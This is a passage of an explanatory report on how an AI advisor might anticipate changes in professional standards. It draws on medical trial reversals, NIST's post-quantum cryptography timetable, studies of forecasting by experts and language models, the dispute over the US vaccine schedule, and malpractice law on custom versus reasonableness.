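| 20, including ISIS-4 | 63,047 | 1.02 (0.96 to 1.08) | 4 of 8 |

After ten trials, most of these experts would have moved early and been wrong. The sceptics had good reasons. One wanted another large study because most of the trials were small, and another thought the effect was unreasonably large and suspected that negative trials had gone unpublished. But hindsight may have helped them, since ISIS-4 was already well known when the experiment was run.

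Four reviewers went on recommending magnesium after ISIS-4. The odds ratios in the table weight trials mainly by size, so ISIS-4 dominates the last row. Another common method gives small trials more weight, and with that method the pooled result still showed a significant benefit (0.65). A couple of the reviewers limited their recommendation to patients who weren't getting clot-dissolving drugs. An AI advisor that pools trials itself would also have to choose a method, and could use that choice to justify either answer.

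*Misleading meta-analysis* lists similar failures besides magnesium, in reviews of nitrates after heart attacks and of aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. But pooled small trials are right more often than these cases suggest. Across 35 comparisons, Kastrati and colleagues found no average difference between very large trials and smaller ones on the same question. Small trials published before the large one were slightly too favourable, by about 5% on the odds ratio. That is a far better record than the one success in 16 for single positive trials in intensive care, although an average difference near zero can hide a few large errors.

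### Tight glucose control in intensive care

Critically ill people often develop high blood sugar. In 2001 a single-centre trial of 1,548 intensive care patients tested using insulin to keep blood sugar close to normal. In the trial, 4.6% of the insulin group died, compared with 8.0% of those on conventional treatment. In 2004 the Surviving Sepsis Campaign recommended keeping blood sugar below 150 milligrams per decilitre.

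In 2009, a trial called NICE-SUGAR (unrelated to NICE) contradicted that result. It involved 6,104 patients at 42 centres in four countries. After 90 days, 28% of the patients on intensive insulin had died, compared with 25% of the others. That is about 30 extra deaths for every 1,000 patients treated, whereas the first trial had seemed to save 34 lives per 1,000. According to Kotani and colleagues, the guideline dropped the recommendation in 2013.

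In 2002 a careful advisor could have seen that all the evidence came from one centre and that nobody had repeated the trial. It could also have remembered that magnesium had looked at least as promising after ten trials. These were reasons to tell a doctor that the result was interesting but needed confirmation.

An advisor that anticipated the next standard might have done worse. If it had predicted in 2002 that guidelines would soon recommend tight control, its forecast would have been correct, but acting on it would have exposed patients to the treatment two years earlier. An advisor can accurately predict what a panel will recommend and still give bad advice, because the panel may recommend a treatment that doesn't help the patient.

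In 2009 NICE-SUGAR, a trial four times the size of the original, contradicted the earlier finding on deaths, but the guideline still recommended tight control. An advisor that read NICE-SUGAR and stopped recommending tight control would have been right, about four years before the written standard changed. The same treatment is therefore an example of both moving too early and moving too late, and the people who made each error were following a reputable guideline.

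### Hormone therapy after the menopause

Hormone therapy shows that a change in a standard can be right for one purpose and mislead people about another. Herrera-Perez and colleagues summarise its history. In the 1940s, doctors began prescribing hormones after the menopause to delay illnesses of ageing. In the 1970s, studies linked oestrogen on its own to cancer of the womb lining, so doctors added progesterone to offset the risk. By the 1990s, hormones were among the most commonly prescribed drugs.

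The Women's Health Initiative, a set of large American trials, compared hormones with a placebo. Its first results, in 2002, turned the professional standard sharply against hormones, and professional bodies have revised their advice again since. A 2013 overview of the trials described a complex pattern of risks and benefits and concluded that women should not take hormones to prevent chronic disease. Prasad and colleagues, quoted by Science-Based Medicine, wrote that hormones meant to protect the heart had proved worse than no treatment, while a 2015 systematic review found no effect on deaths overall or on deaths from heart disease, stroke or cancer.

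Before 2002 a careful advisor could have noticed that the case for prevention relied heavily on observational studies. Women who choose to take a preventive drug may be healthier, richer or more attentive to their health than those who don't, so they would tend to live longer whatever the drug did. The scare over womb cancer had already shown that long-term use could cause unexpected harm.

After 2002, the danger was overcorrection. The finding on prevention applied to healthy women asking whether hormones would protect their hearts, but not to women who couldn't sleep because of hot flushes. An advisor that had simply extended the trend would have steered both groups away from hormones. A forecast that "the standard is turning against hormones" is useful only if it specifies which women it applies to and what they would take the drug for.

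### What separated sound early moves from unsound ones

The table sets out what an early advisor could have cited in the four cases with the clearest figures.

| Treatment | Early evidence | Later large trials | Effect of moving early |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Streptokinase | 8 trials, 2,432 patients; odds of death 26% lower | 11,712 and 17,187 patients; fewer deaths in both | Lives saved |
| Magnesium | 10 trials, 3,685 patients; odds of death 36% lower | Over 50,000 patients; no benefit | Useless treatment |
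| Early goal-directed therapy | 1 trial, 263 patients; 44% died against 57% | 4,201 patients in three trials; no difference | Higher costs |
| Tight glucose control | 1 trial, 1,548 patients; 4.6% died against 8.0% | 6,104 patients; 28% died against 25% | Lives lost |

Replication clearly matters, since both treatments supported by a single trial failed. But counting trials isn't enough, because magnesium had ten and also failed. If small trials share a flaw, or if the negative ones go unpublished, adding more of them only makes the wrong answer look more certain. One large, blinded trial at many centres would have been more useful than several more small ones.

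The size of an effect is useful to an advisor mainly when tracked over time. For streptokinase, the pooled odds ratio was 0.74 in 1973 and 0.76 in 1985, and ISIS-2 then found nearly the same effect, a 25% reduction in the odds. For magnesium, the pooled odds ratio rose from 0.40 to 0.64 as the trials got larger, before ISIS-4 brought it to about 1, meaning no effect. If the estimated effect shrinks as better evidence arrives, it will probably shrink further. With only two treatments behind it, this pattern is no more than a warning sign, but an advisor can check for it before the final trial.

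All four treatments in the table had early evidence on deaths, the outcome patients care about most, and three of them still failed. Measuring the right outcome therefore doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion, but it does guard against accepting a better laboratory value or heart tracing as proof that patients do better. For example, Antman and colleagues found that one class of drugs for irregular heartbeat significantly increased deaths after a heart attack, although correcting the rhythm sounds like an obvious benefit.

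How easily a patient can reverse a decision differs from how easily a profession can reverse a standard. Someone having a heart attack could die waiting for better evidence. In the GISSI trial, streptokinase helped most when given within three hours of the first pain. A woman considering hormones to prevent disease loses little by waiting if she feels well. If she does start, she can stop when the evidence changes, though stopping won't undo harm that has already occurred.

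An early recommendation can be hard to remove from the standard. Among the intensive care trials that guidelines later dropped or advised against, the median time from first citation to that change was nine years. The US Food and Drug Administration reversed one early decision faster. In 2008 it approved bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer under its accelerated approval programme. Later evidence showed that the drug, which cost $88,000 a year per patient, did not improve overall survival, and the agency withdrew the approval in November 2011. That took about three years, a third of the median for the intensive care guidelines, though still a long time for the patients who took the drug.

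## Forecasting the next version of a standard

An advisor that starts from a base rate needs to know which signs of a coming revision justify departing from that rate. The table ranks five signs by how well they predict the official text.

| Signal | What an advisor may infer | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adopted change with a later start date | The new rule and the day it begins, unless a court or the issuing body intervenes | Germany's rule letting tenants object by email from January 2025 |
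| Published draft | The direction and most of the content, though details may change | NIST's 2024 draft timetable, described below |
| Completed large trial not yet in the guideline | What the evidence now shows, but not when or how the panel will respond | NICE-SUGAR, about four years before the sepsis guideline changed |
| Registered trial still running | That an answer is coming and roughly when | Magnesium before ISIS-4 reported |
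| Trend in opinion | That some experts doubt the current standard | The general turn against hormone therapy after 2002 |

For a patient, however, a large trial can matter more than a draft standard, because the trial is direct evidence about a treatment, while the draft shows only what a committee intends to publish. A panel may also go against the latest trial, as the Canadian panel did on preventive antibiotics.

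A running trial is mostly useful to the advisor as a sign of when to check the standard again, because the standard changes only if the panel acts on the result. Suppose a trial has a 40% chance of overturning a pooled result, the upper figure from the reversal studies. If reviewers then change their conclusion 36% of the time, as Cochrane's did, the chance of a changed conclusion is about 14%.

### NIST's timetable for retiring public-key encryption

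The clearest announced change comes from computer security. Public-key encryption lets two computers agree on a secret key over the open internet (key establishment) and lets a recipient check who sent a message (a digital signature). Most of it relies on RSA or elliptic curves, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. Nobody has built such a computer, but NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published replacements in August 2024.

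*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's plan for retiring cryptographic methods that are vulnerable to quantum computers. NIST will deprecate these methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). Organisations may still use a deprecated method, but at their own risk. An executive order from June 2026 sets earlier deadlines for the most sensitive federal systems (Coker, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*, 2026). New purchases for national security systems face a deadline within weeks, according to EconoTimes' *NSA Warns Future Quantum Computers Could Break Widely Used Public-Key Cryptography* (2026).

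| Date | Who or what it covers | Requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases for US national security systems | Meet the National Security Agency's post-quantum rules |
| 31 December 2030 | Federal high-value assets and high-impact systems | Post-quantum key establishment |
| After 2030 | Systems that follow NIST's standards | RSA and elliptic curves deprecated |
| 31 December 2031 | Federal high-value assets and high-impact systems | Post-quantum digital signatures |
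| After 2035 | Systems that follow NIST's standards | RSA and elliptic curves disallowed |

An advisor can easily confuse the 2030 and 2035 deadlines. *NIST mulls more 'aggressive' timeline on PQC migration* (Johnson, 2026) says the government moved its timeline from 2035 to 2030, but the 2030 deadline covers only key establishment in the most sensitive systems.

The timetable also shows how far to trust a draft, since the draft had the two main dates right but got a detail wrong. The November 2024 version, reproduced in *NIST's Roadmap*, would have deprecated only weaker keys, such as 2,048-bit RSA, after 2030. Stronger ones had no deprecation date before the 2035 ban. When Moody (2024) announced the draft in *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, a reader on the mailing list replied that it seemed odd to treat a method as acceptable until a few months before banning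 it. According to Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, the final version deprecates approved keys of every size after 2030. An organisation that bought equipment limited to 3,072-bit RSA because of the draft therefore lost five years of full approval.

Even the final version may not last long. On 2 December 2026, US agencies disclosed that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The next day, NIST (2026) told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to the new methods. Johnson reports that NIST also promised a faster timetable, just over five weeks after publishing the final one.

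In early December 2026, an advisor should give 2030 and 2035 as the dates in force and add that NIST plans to replace them with earlier ones. It shouldn't say what the new dates will be, because NIST hasn't announced them.

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several rumours that spread in the absence of firm information. In one, the security writer Bruce Schneier reported that a reliable source had told him P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, was broken. Rob Joyce, formerly of the National Security Agency, thought people were reading too much into the announcements. An advisor to a website owner doesn't have to decide who is right. Google has announced that from 15 March 2027 its Chrome browser will reject certificate authorities' keys that use P-256, so an affected site needs a new certificate by then either way.

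The behaviour of people with inside knowledge is also evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic, which found the undisclosed weaknesses, say there is no immediate threat, but they have moved up the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027 (Johnson 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). An advisor can reasonably infer that the companies don't expect the old methods to remain safe for long, but it can't infer which method is weak.

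### Why planning ahead is already the current advice

In medicine, acting on a future guideline usually means departing from the current one. NIST, however, currently advises organisations to prepare for the future standard, so an advisor that recommends preparing is following current guidance.

One reason is that attackers can copy encrypted data today and keep it until a quantum computer can decrypt it. According to an inequality by the cryptographer Michele Mosca, some data will be exposed if x + y > z, where x is how many years the data must stay secret, y is how many years the migration will take, and z is how many years remain until a capable quantum computer exists. If a hospital must protect its records for 20 years and needs five years to migrate, the records are safe only if no such computer appears for 25 years. Coker cites warnings from technology companies that one could appear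 within five years.

Migration is also slow. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* that earlier changes of this kind took 10 to 20 years because hardware, software libraries and certificates all had to support the new methods. A hospital that waits until 2030 to begin could easily miss the 2035 date. NIST's requirements don't bind every private business, but a hospital's suppliers may follow them anyway.

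The hospital still shouldn't turn RSA off tomorrow, because that would cut it off from every partner that hasn't migrated. Soghoian argues that a rushed migration costs much more than a planned one and can take important systems down. Under a standard notice in the report by Moody and colleagues, existing requirements "remain operative" until each of the related NIST publications still being written is complete, though agencies may wish to follow their development for planning. A sound answer to the hospital takes the same approach. The hospital can keep RSA running for now, list every system that uses it, and refuse to buy equipment that can't be upgraded.

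People can know that a standard will change without knowing what will replace it. Dustin Moody, who leads NIST's work on the new methods, told Johnson that newly discovered flaws had eliminated at least one candidate in every round of evaluation. In 2022, two researchers broke a candidate called SIKE in about an hour on an ordinary computer. An organisation that had installed it early would have been less secure than before, even though it was right about quantum computers. NIST now allows hybrid systems, which combine an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. Hybrid systems need more computing power and add complexity, but they protect an organisation that forecasts the change correctly and chooses the wrong replacement.

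### How well experts and models predict trial results

Medical panels rarely announce their plans so far ahead, so an advisor may try to predict the evidence itself. Jonathan Kimmelman's group at McGill University has tested whether experts can do this. In *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?* (2021), Benjamin, Mandel and colleagues asked 137 cancer specialists how likely each of five ongoing trials in their field was to succeed on its main outcome.

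The forecasts were graded using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, whatever happens.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| Random probabilities | 0.33 |
| Individual oncologists, on average | 0.29 |
| Oncologists' forecasts combined | 0.25 |
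| Always 50% | 0.25 |
| Algorithm trained on base rates | 0.19 |

The oncologists' forecasts averaged 34%, slightly below the 40% of trials that succeeded. But they could hardly tell the successes from the failures. Given one successful trial and one failed trial, they assigned the successful one a higher probability 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The study covered three specialties and at most 15 trials, so the exact scores are uncertain. Still, the results give an advisor little reason to change a recommendation based on a specialist's confidence about a trial in progress.

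The people running a trial know more about it, but they are also more hopeful. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), from the same group, surveyed 740 lead investigators about their own studies. Their forecasts of the main outcome had a Brier score of 0.25, no better than always answering 50%. But they ranked the trials fairly well. When one trial succeeded and another failed, the successful one had the higher forecast about 76% of the time, so much of the error came from probabilities that were too high. An advisor could learn something from which investigators are most confident, provided it lowers all of their probabilities.

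Language models have done better on a different task. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) built a test called BrainBench by pairing abstracts from a neuroscience journal with copies in which they altered the results. The models picked the real abstract 81.4% of the time, compared with 63.4% for 171 human experts and 50% for guessing. These models are now well out of date.

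The 81.4% doesn't show that a model could predict four in five clinical trials, because someone had already done each study, written it up and reduced the possibilities to two. An altered result may also fit poorly with the rest of the abstract, and a model can detect that without knowing any neuroscience. A doctor asking about a trial that is still running has no finished abstracts to compare.

Results depend heavily on the task and the training. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could predict which of two research ideas would perform better in experiments. Unmodified leading models of the time did no better than chance. A version of GPT-4.1 trained for the task and given a tool for searching papers was right 77% of the time. On a smaller set of questions about language technology, it scored 64.4%, while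 human experts scored 48.9%. Newer models may do better without special training, but success at comparing software experiments is weak evidence that a model can make similar predictions about drugs.

None of these studies asked anyone to predict a guideline. To do that, a forecaster has to predict the trial's results, how the panel will interpret them and when the next version will come out, and each prediction adds error.

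### When the answer leaks into the test

Past trials and guidelines make convenient test questions because the answers are known, but those answers may also be in a model's training text. If that text includes NIST's final timetable, asking the model to "predict" the timetable from the 2024 draft tests its memory.

Testers sometimes use an older model and restrict its search to pages published before the event. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that later information gets through such date filters. Soghoian's post, for example, is dated 4 December 2026, but he updated it on 7 December, and it now describes a company statement from 5 December and a news report from 6 December. A filter set to 4 December could admit the page and so give the model information about both later events.

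The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. ChronoEvo contains only recommendations that changed, so a model that always predicted "this will change" would score 100% on it but would be useless to a patient.

A clean test records the forecast before anyone knows the answer. ForecastBench, which Karger, Bastani and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses only questions that nobody can answer when the models respond. For professional standards, a tester could list every recommendation in guidelines due for revision, including routine ones, and record each model's probabilities with the date and a copy of the documents it saw. The tester would then check the forecasts against the new versions when they come out. A tester could already ask models whether NIST's promised timetable will disallow 2,048-bit RSA before 2035.

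A model's forecasts must be scored against an uninformed forecast. Suppose 5 of 100 recommendations change. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, and always answering 5% gives 0.0475, where lower is better. A model that scores 0.05 does much better than the first forecast but slightly worse than the second, which uses only the base rate. If the model instead gave 50% to ten recommendations, including the five that changed, and 0% to the rest, it would score 0.025. With only five changes, though, one lucky guess would shift the score considerably, so a convincing test needs hundreds of recommendations and several years.

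### A predictable change that may not be an improvement

A correct forecast of a standard can still lead to bad advice, as with tight glucose control. The same could happen with American childhood vaccination, where the standard is changing for reasons unrelated to new evidence.

For decades the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, and the American Academy of Pediatrics gave nearly the same advice on childhood vaccines. A committee of outside experts reviewed each vaccine's benefits, safety and cost for the CDC and revisited its guidance as evidence accumulated. In *How to navigate conflicting childhood vaccine guidance* (Parker, 2026), former CDC official Jennifer Layden calls the outside experts and the continuous review important safeguards.

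Early in 2026 the CDC announced that it was cutting the number of immunizations it recommends for all children from 17 to 11, CBS News' *Trump signs order directing CDC to align with assessment* reports. It limited the others, including the vaccines against flu, rotavirus and hepatitis A, to children at higher risk or left the decision to parents and their doctors. The American Academy of Pediatrics still recommends all three routinely. It now maintains its own schedule, which 12 medical and health organisations endorse.

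The legal position has since changed several times. Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026) covers a federal court's March injunction in a suit by the Academy and others. The plaintiffs argued that the health department had broken administrative law in changing both the committee and the schedule. The injunction halted the new schedule, and the government appealed, according to Law360's *Med Groups Slam HHS 'Red Herring' Bid To Fast-Track Appeal*. In May President Trump signed an order directing the CDC towards fewer vaccines. Another order, on 10 August, again called for a shorter universal list, and for separate measles, mumps and rubella shots, at separate visits where possible. Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule* describes the August order as a response to a legal setback.

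The two sides disagree about what should count as a reason for change. Federal officials point to other wealthy countries that recommend fewer vaccines universally. The major medical organisations reply that scientific evidence doesn't support the changes and that children could catch preventable diseases. A country's schedule reflects its health system and how common each disease is there, so a shorter list elsewhere doesn't show that an American child is better off without a vaccine.

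In June 2026 an advisor could have predicted with some confidence that the White House would keep pushing for a shorter list of recommended vaccines, and the August order would have confirmed the prediction. But that forecast contained no information about rotavirus. A baby has to start the rotavirus vaccine before 15 weeks of age, so parents who skipped it because federal advice seemed to be moving toward dropping it could not start it a year later if they changed their minds.

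The federal vaccine schedule and the Academy's may continue to diverge, so "the next version of the standard" has no single meaning here. An advisor has to name the body whose schedule it is using and check whether a court has halted that schedule. It should look up school requirements separately, because the states set them. Brown (2026) reports in *Pediatricians and health officials are sidestepping Trump's CDC on vaccine advice* that some paediatricians already direct families away from the CDC to other websites, including their own.

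A chatbot's answer may not reveal any such choice. A model trained on text from before 2026 would probably give the CDC's old schedule, which no longer matches the federal announcement but is close to what the Academy recommends today. Anyone testing which schedule chatbots follow would need to ask for the schedule's issuing body and date as well as the list of vaccines. Otherwise, they couldn't distinguish a model that took the dispute into account and chose the Academy's schedule from one whose training data didn't cover the dispute.

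## How courts judge advice when the standard is moving

A patient who suffers harm may sue years after getting the advice, and by then the professional standard may have changed. The court has to decide what a competent professional should have done on the day of the advice. Some American courts use a custom measure, under which a doctor who did what others in the specialty usually did was not negligent. Others use a reasonableness measure, asking what a reasonable doctor would have done and treating common practice only as evidence.

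Courts judge most businesses by whether they acted reasonably. They judged doctors the same way in 1900, according to *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024), but later let the profession set its own standard. Courts reasoned that lay jurors can't evaluate medical methods and that doctors put patients' interests first. In 2017 Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld a decision that customary care "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective". Wyoming's Supreme Court has taken the opposite view, that a doctor can't excuse negligence by showing that other doctors do the same.

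Custom is also hard to establish. Expert witnesses often don't know what share of doctors would have acted as the defendant did, and one physician-lawyer has suggested that only a national survey could measure it. An AI advisor has the same problem. It can look up a guideline, but Peters cites research in which nearly half of physicians didn't follow guidelines.

### The tugs without working radios

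The best-known American ruling on custom arose from a storm in March 1928. Two tugs, the Montrose and the Hooper, were each towing three coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank the last barge in each tow. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts at ten in the morning and ten in the evening. After the morning forecast, four other tows took shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater. The evening forecast was worse, but the masters of the Montrose and the Hooper did not hear it because their own radios were not working, and both tugs passed the breakwater around midnight.

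Only one towing company supplied its tugs with radios, while the others left the matter to their crews. Judge Learned Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*, held the tugs liable anyway. He wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must in the end decide what care requires. (The barges were unseaworthy too, so they shared the liability.)

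This passage goes further than the case required. Hand added that there was no custom about radios, because some tugs had them and some didn't. He therefore only had to side with the more careful part of the trade, not overrule all of it.

### The eye test that the profession did not require

A court did overrule a whole specialty in 1974. Barbara Helling had been seeing two ophthalmologists since 1959, and they blamed her eye trouble on her contact lenses. In October 1968 one of them measured the pressure in her eyes for the first time and found glaucoma, a disease in which high pressure gradually destroys the optic nerve, usually with few symptoms. She was 32 and had lost almost all her peripheral vision.

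Experts for both sides agreed that the specialty didn't require routine pressure tests for patients under 40. One of her doctors put the rate of glaucoma in that age group at about one in 25,000, compared with 2% to 3% in older people. The jury found for the doctors and an appeal court agreed, but Washington State's Supreme Court reversed. Justice Hunter (1974), in *Helling v. Carey*, quoted Hand's passage and held the doctors negligent as a matter of law, so a new trial would decide only the damages. He reasoned that the test was simple, harmless and relatively cheap, and would have revealed the disease in time.

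### The objection from hindsight

By the time of the trial, everyone knew that Helling was the one patient in 25,000 with glaucoma, but her doctors had to decide whether to test her without knowing that. Protecting her by rule would have meant testing roughly 25,000 young patients for each case of glaucoma, probably more than once each. The court didn't estimate the total cost or how many healthy people would have had abnormal readings and needed further tests. Justice Utter agreed with the result but thought it illogical to call the doctors unreasonable. He thought the court was coming close to strict liability, which makes people pay for harm even when they aren't at fault.

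Jurors are prone to the same error. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on missed tumours. He wrote that once somebody has pointed out an abnormality on a scan, it is hard to persuade jurors that a trained radiologist should be excused for missing it.

The reply is that courts can judge a decision by what people knew when they made it. In the tug case, Hand had unusually good evidence of what people knew, because other masters had heard a forecast the same day and taken shelter. Even so, his opinion contains some hindsight. In 1932, four years after the barges sank, he wrote that a good radio could "now" be bought at small cost. The reply works less well for Helling's doctors, because none of the experts said that careful colleagues were already testing people her age.

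Neither ruling required anyone to predict a new standard, because the evening forecast was already on the air and ophthalmologists already used the pressure test on older patients. An AI advisor that repeats an outdated guideline because it didn't search is in much the same position as the tugs' owner, since an update was available and easy to get.

### The 2024 restatement

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers, publishes restatements, which summarise judge-made law and sometimes suggest improvements. Courts often cite restatements but don't have to follow them. In May 2024 the Institute's members approved its first restatement of malpractice law. It defines reasonable medical care as care "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in comparable circumstances.

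Juries can now sometimes override medical custom, according to the summary of a JAMA article reproduced in the American Law Institute's *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025). But they can't do so just because they would have preferred more care. Hall (2026), one of the new standard's drafters, explains in *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* that if professionals agree on what the standard of care requires, the jury may not second-guess them. A patient has to show that doctors themselves think the common practice falls short of competent care.

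Helling would therefore probably lose under the restatement, because the experts in her case agreed that competent ophthalmologists didn't need to test her. A law firm's Healthcare Perspectives Blog reports that the restatement's commentary calls her case "anomalous". It also notes that courts must consider the state of medical knowledge and the treatments available "at the time", which partly answers the hindsight objection.

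Juries also do not seem eager to overrule doctors. Peters, who advised the drafters and supports the new definition, reports that patients win only about half of the jury trials that independent medical experts think they should win.

The restatement also treats guidelines differently depending on whether the doctor or the patient relies on them. Hall imagines a doctor who tells a woman at low risk of breast cancer that she doesn't need a mammogram every year, in line with the USPSTF's recommendation of one every two years. Twenty months after her last scan, she learns that she has advanced cancer. If the court admits the USPSTF guideline as evidence, it can be enough for a jury to clear the doctor, though the patient's expert can still argue against it. If the patient relies on the American Cancer Society's advice to screen every year, she also needs an expert to support her claim. Hall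 reasons that several approaches may be competent, so departing from one guideline doesn't prove negligence. Larry Stewart and Robert Peck, two lawyers who represent patients, consider the difference unfair.

States adopt restatements separately, and this one is still new. As of March 2025, no reported court opinion appeared to have examined it, according to the Healthcare Perspectives Blog. The US Supreme Court has since cited it in *Chiles v. Salazar*, according to the American Law Institute's *Supreme Court Cites Torts 3d* (2026). That case was about free speech and Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors, so it didn't change any state's malpractice law.

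Many states had moved away from custom long before. Peters counted 12 jurisdictions that had expressly rejected it by 2000 and nine more that had endorsed a reasonable-physician standard. In 2024 he put the total at nearly half the states. According to the JAMA article, however, many courts will likely keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now. Because states differ, an advisor has to know which state's law applies.

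English courts also defer to doctors, including those in the minority. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept the treatment, even if other doctors would not. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that this opinion must have a logical basis, though judges rarely reject an opinion for lacking one. This gives some room to a doctor who is slightly ahead of or behind most colleagues.

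### What the two measures mean for timing

A guideline recommended tight glucose control in intensive care from 2004 to 2013, even though the NICE-SUGAR trial produced a contrary result in 2009. This example shows how the choice of measure could affect doctors who acted at different times. The table assumes that most doctors followed the guideline and that courts apply each measure as described above.

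| Doctor's decision | Position under custom | Position under the 2024 restatement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2002: starts tight control because guidelines will probably recommend it | Weak | Depends on experts who think one trial was enough |
| 2006: uses tight control, as the guideline recommends | Strong | Strong, with the guideline as evidence |
| 2010: continues tight control, as the guideline still recommends | Strong | Weaker, because the patient's expert can cite NICE-SUGAR |
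| 2010: stops tight control because of NICE-SUGAR | Weak | Stronger, because the doctor's expert can cite the trial |

When courts judge doctors by professional custom, doctors are safest changing their methods when the profession does, even if the profession is late. University physicians told Peters it was safer to "stay in the pack" with discredited methods than to abandon them. A standard based on competence or reasonableness gives more protection to a doctor who acts on published evidence and can penalise one who ignores it.

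The doctor who starts early in 2002 gets almost no legal protection from having predicted the guideline correctly. A court would ask what competent doctors thought in 2002, so a guideline issued later couldn't support the defence. This legal risk is one to weigh when deciding whether to advise ahead of the standard.

A patient's agreement can provide some legal protection for nonstandard advice. The American Law Institute's page for its restatement, *Torts*, lists a section on agreements to take a nonstandard approach to care, and the Supreme Court observed in *Chiles* that malpractice law sometimes lets people consent to a departure from the prevailing standard. This could help a doctor who explains the current standard, says why it may change and asks whether the patient wants to depart from it. It would do little for an advisor that changed its recommendation without saying so, because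 patients can't agree to a departure they don't know about.

### When AI becomes part of the standard

Technology can change what counts as competent care, and lawsuits may follow quickly. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites Berlin's data from Cook County, Illinois, on how long it took someone to sue over the use of each new kind of scan. It took more than ten years for ultrasound, eight for CT and four for MRI.

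AI may be the next technology to change the standard. In Diagnostic Imaging's *What About Medicolegal Issues When AI Becomes the Standard of Care?* (2026), the physician Nina Kottler suggests that AI will eventually be part of the standard of care and wonders what legal problems could arise where nobody uses it. Hand's reasoning about radios supports her concern, because a court could decide that a hospital was too slow to adopt a cheap, reliable AI tool that some other hospitals already relied on.

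That argument depends on proof that the tool helps patients. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO in *Science*. The system works through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of very hard cases correctly, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

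These are large differences, but EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. The technology site TechCrunch objected that real hospitals give such difficult cases to specialists or teams, not generalists. The study is a good reason to test the system in hospitals, which Microsoft plans to do, but it doesn't yet show that a doctor who works without the system is incompetent, particularly since courts should consider a provider's resources under the restatement.

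Where hospitals already use AI, jurors may hold its findings against a doctor. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues tested this in a study that NEJM AI published in June 2025. They gave more than 1,300 lay people hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The participants received different information about AI and decided whether the radiologist was liable. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, give these results for the brain bleed:

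| Information about AI | Participants who sided with the patient |
| --- | --- |
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI detected the bleed | 72.9% |

Compared with no AI, a correct AI warning raised the share siding with the patient by about 17 percentage points, while an AI that made the same mistake as the radiologist lowered it by about six. In the lung cancer case, the share was also higher when AI had detected the cancer (78.7%) than when AI had missed it.

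Participants were more lenient when they knew the AI's error rates. Bernstein suggests that people otherwise assume AI "gets everything perfect". A hospital could therefore help its radiologists by keeping good records of how often its AI is wrong.

An important limit of the design is that the AI was right whenever it disagreed with the radiologist. In practice, radiologists also correctly dismiss false alarms, but patients have no reason to sue when they do. Jurors would mostly see disagreements in which the AI was right, so even accurate evidence about a single case could make the AI look more reliable than it is. The cases were also invented, so the percentages don't predict real verdicts.

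Bernstein worries that doctors will order unnecessary scans to protect themselves. Reading the same scan twice may protect them without extra scans. In a follow-up study using the brain bleed case, 75% of mock jurors blamed a radiologist who read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. The share fell to 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. The study didn't explore why, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

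The same pressure could affect advice about changing standards. Suppose an AI advisor warns a doctor in writing that a guideline will probably change, but the doctor still follows the current one. If the patient is harmed and the guideline does change, a jury might treat the warning much as these participants treated the flagged scan. Bernstein's team didn't test forecasts, but a record of how often the advisor's past forecasts were wrong would seem to be useful evidence for the doctor.

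Doctors who follow an AI's advice to give nonstandard care are probably safer from lawsuits than many think, according to a study described in Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*. Researchers at Georgetown University and ETH Zurich asked 2,000 American adults about a physician who accepted or rejected an AI's advice to give either standard or nonstandard care. The survey is evidence of lay opinion, but a judge who applies the custom measure may still tell jurors that the usual practice decides the case.

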